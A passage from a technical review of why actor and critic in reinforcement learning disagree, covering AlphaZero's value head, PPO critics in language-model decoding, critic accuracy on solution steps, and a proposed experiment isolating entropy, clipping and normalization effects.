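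Actors and critics can disagree even without these parts of PPO. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, whose loss has no entropy bonus, clipping or advantages. AlphaZero trains its policy to imitate the results of a search and its value head to predict who wins. In tic-tac-toe, the agent learned to play optimally, but its value head sometimes predicted a loss where its policy chose a winning move. The errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited.

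The measure of disagreement was the KL divergence between the policy and a softmax of the next states' values. This is like the log-odds check with the temperature fixed at 1, and it counts some harmless differences as disagreement. With two moves worth +1 and −1, the softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 0.88, so a policy that always wins gets a divergence of 0.13 even if every value is correct. The direct contradictions in tic-tac-toe are therefore stronger evidence than the average divergence.

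### What value heads show in language models

Liu and colleagues used PPO critics to guide text generation. For each token, their method searches over possible continuations, using the policy to propose tokens and the critic to evaluate partial texts. Compared with using the policy alone, the search raised the success rate from 52 to 87 percent when the goal was text with a positive sentiment, and from 65 to 91 percent when the goal was a negative sentiment.

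The critic was much less useful without the search. Using it to pick the best of 50 finished texts made almost no difference. In a chatbot experiment, choosing each token by the critic's values lowered the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89, while the search raised it to 1.75.

These gains show that the critic contains useful information the policy doesn't fully use, but they don't show that the two had different objectives. Looking ahead with accurate values can improve any policy that isn't already optimal, including one trained on return alone. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) attributes the limits of earlier value-guided methods to a distributional gap between guided text and the text the critic learned from.

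More recent work suggests that a critic's value estimates often don't reflect which steps of a solution help. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared PPO's value estimates with success rates from 128 continuations at each of nine points in a response. They checked whether the critic correctly predicted if the success rate would rise or fall from one point to the next. Its accuracy fell from 50.3 to 45.9 percent during training, no better than guessing. In one response, a false claim cut the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

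Several kinds of critic were trained with the actor frozen, to isolate the effect of the critic's design. A standard critic correctly indicated whether the success rate rose or fell only 50.5 percent of the time. Noise in the measured success rates explains little of this, since accuracy was only 51.2 percent on the changes that stood out most clearly from the noise. A critic that sums a contribution from each token to form its estimate reached 52.7 percent, and 53.9 percent on the clearer changes. Even with that critic, a reader couldn't rely on a single rise or fall in the estimate to identify a good step.

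A missing input can also cause errors in the critic's value estimates. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proves that a critic trained on several environments without an input that identifies the current one learns an average of their values. It can then overestimate the value of every state in a hard environment and underestimate the value of every state in an easy one. Adding that input removes this error.

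### Which disagreements come from the loss terms?

None of these comparisons separates the effects of entropy, clipping and normalization from other causes. The closest is Dimitrov and Spigler's (2026) study of simulated cancer treatment, *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*. They trained an actor to imitate a hand-tuned controller, and it cured the tumor in all 30 test runs. Further training with SAC reduced the cure rate to zero within 1,000 gradient steps. The collapse did not require an entropy bonus, since it happened with all five entropy coefficients they tried, including zero, and with TD3, an actor-critic method without an entropy term.

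Dimitrov and Spigler also examined one collapsed agent's critic in the states along the controller's path to a cure. In 96 percent of those states, the critic assigned a higher value to the collapsed policy's dose than to the controller's. They interpret this as a ranking error but say it doesn't prove that the critic caused the collapse.

The critic's estimates may have been accurate. An action value assumes that the current policy makes all later choices, and this policy never cured anyone, so one good dose followed by the policy's usual treatment might be no better. The average difference in value between the two doses was 1.26, tiny beside the 10,000-point reward for a cure, as we would expect if neither dose led to one. Running the collapsed policy after each dose and measuring the returns would show whether the estimates were accurate.

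A cleaner experiment would use a game small enough to calculate exact action values for any policy. Researchers could train agents with every combination of entropy bonus, clipping and advantage normalization, using separate networks for the actor and critic and many random seeds. Each of the eight combinations would need three versions:

- sampled actions with a learned critic
- sampled actions with exact advantages
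- exact gradients, with no sampling

Comparing the first two versions would isolate critic error, and comparing the last two would isolate sampling noise. With exact gradients, any remaining disagreement between the policy and the exact action values would come from the loss terms or unfinished training. In theory, an entropy bonus alone should leave log-odds in this version equal to the value difference divided by $c$, normalization should change that ratio, and clipping should not affect where training settles.

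The researchers could then change the game after training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. If the actor and critic disagreed equally often under all eight combinations, the disagreement would come from how the networks generalize, not from the terms in the actor's loss.
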